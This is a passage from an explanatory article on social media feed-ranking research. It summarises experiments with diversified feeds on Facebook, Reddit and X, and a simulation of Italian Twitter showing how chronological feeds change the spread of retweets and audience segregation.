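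Reports of good experiences on the platforms fell when feeds became more varied, by 0.068 standard deviations with Add News and 0.064 with Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and challenges to people's assumptions can be unpleasant, and that the new posts, which came from accounts users did not follow, may have displaced posts they valued. On Facebook, some of the displaced posts must have come from friends, but the researchers did not separate the effect of losing them from the effect of the new material.

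Averaged over the five rankings, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Diverse Approval was the exception, reducing time on X with no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit. Together with the Bluesky result, this suggests that, unlike TipTop's random feed, a redesigned feed need not drive people away.

### What happens to the audience as a whole

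Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, since creators would adapt and users who became less polarized would share less polarizing posts. Their experiment could not test either prediction, because it changed the feeds of only a small minority of users.

An experiment can also miss how much audiences overlap. Each person's feed might become slightly more mixed while the readers of left-wing and right-wing outlets remain as separate as before. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, from October 2026, estimates this overlap with a simulation of the Italian debate on Twitter, in which the "leaders" are politicians and news outlets.

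The simulation treats being shown a post and reacting to it as separate steps. For one user and one leader in a given month,

expected retweets = V × q × p

V is the number of leaders' posts the user sees, q is the fraction that come from this leader, and p is the chance that the user retweets one after seeing it. The recommender affects q, which is larger for leaders who post often and for leaders retweeted by users with similar tastes. The user's habits determine p, which the model estimates from the proportion of the leader's posts the user retweeted the month before. To simulate a chronological feed, the researchers changed only q, making it depend on how often each leader posted and counting only leaders the user had already retweeted.

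In this invented example, a user sees 120 posts from three outlets that post equally often, and is more likely to retweet the first.

| | Chance of a retweet | Ranked: posts seen | Ranked: retweets | Chronological: posts seen | Chronological: retweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet A | 10% | 80 | 8 | 40 | 4 |
| Outlet B | 5% | 20 | 1 | 40 | 2 |
| Outlet C | 5% | 20 | 1 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | | 120 | 10 | 120 | 8 |

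The user's habits are the same in both feeds. With the chronological feed, retweets fall from 10 to 8 but spread more evenly across the three leaders. The researchers measure this spread by the effective number of leaders, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each leader's share of the retweets. In the example, it rises from 1.5 to 2.7, out of a possible 3.

The simulation of real users gave the same pattern. When everyone had a chronological feed, the average user made 1.5 fewer retweets a month, and the effective number of leaders rose by about one. The model tends to shrink differences in this measure by about half, so the true gain might be nearer two. Segregation also fell in every run. Modularity, which is high when the leaders' audiences form separate clusters, dropped by 0.11. Even when only a random 10% of users had the chronological feed, segregation fell in 86% of runs.

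They also simulated short videos that teach people to recognise manipulation, which change p but not q. The videos reduced retweets by about as much as the chronological feed did, but left segregation essentially unchanged. Another simulation weakened the recommender's preference for similar users and for leaders who post often. This raised retweets by 3.8 per user and produced about a tenth of the chronological feed's improvements in variety and segregation.

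The model described users' retweets better than copying the previous month's in 54 of 55 months, the exception being March 2020, when Italy went into lockdown. It tracked segregation less well than the other measures, with a correlation of 0.61 between simulated and real values. It covers only people who retweeted these accounts in every month of a year. It also assumes that people see as many posts with a chronological feed as with a ranked one, but people spent about a fifth less time on Facebook when their feed was chronological, so the model probably underestimates the fall in retweets.

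The simulation also does not capture some effects that individual experiments miss. Within a month, its users respond independently of one another, so the fall in segregation is the sum of their separate responses. A large enough experiment could in principle measure that fall by comparing how much audiences overlap within each group.

Effects that pass from one person to another are harder to observe. The simulation also leaves them out, and it keeps the leaders' posts as they were. Assigning connected people to the same feed, as Tencent's researchers did on Weixin, can reveal how friends influence one another. Creators' responses are even harder to measure, because few creators will change what they post until a large part of their audience has the new feed.
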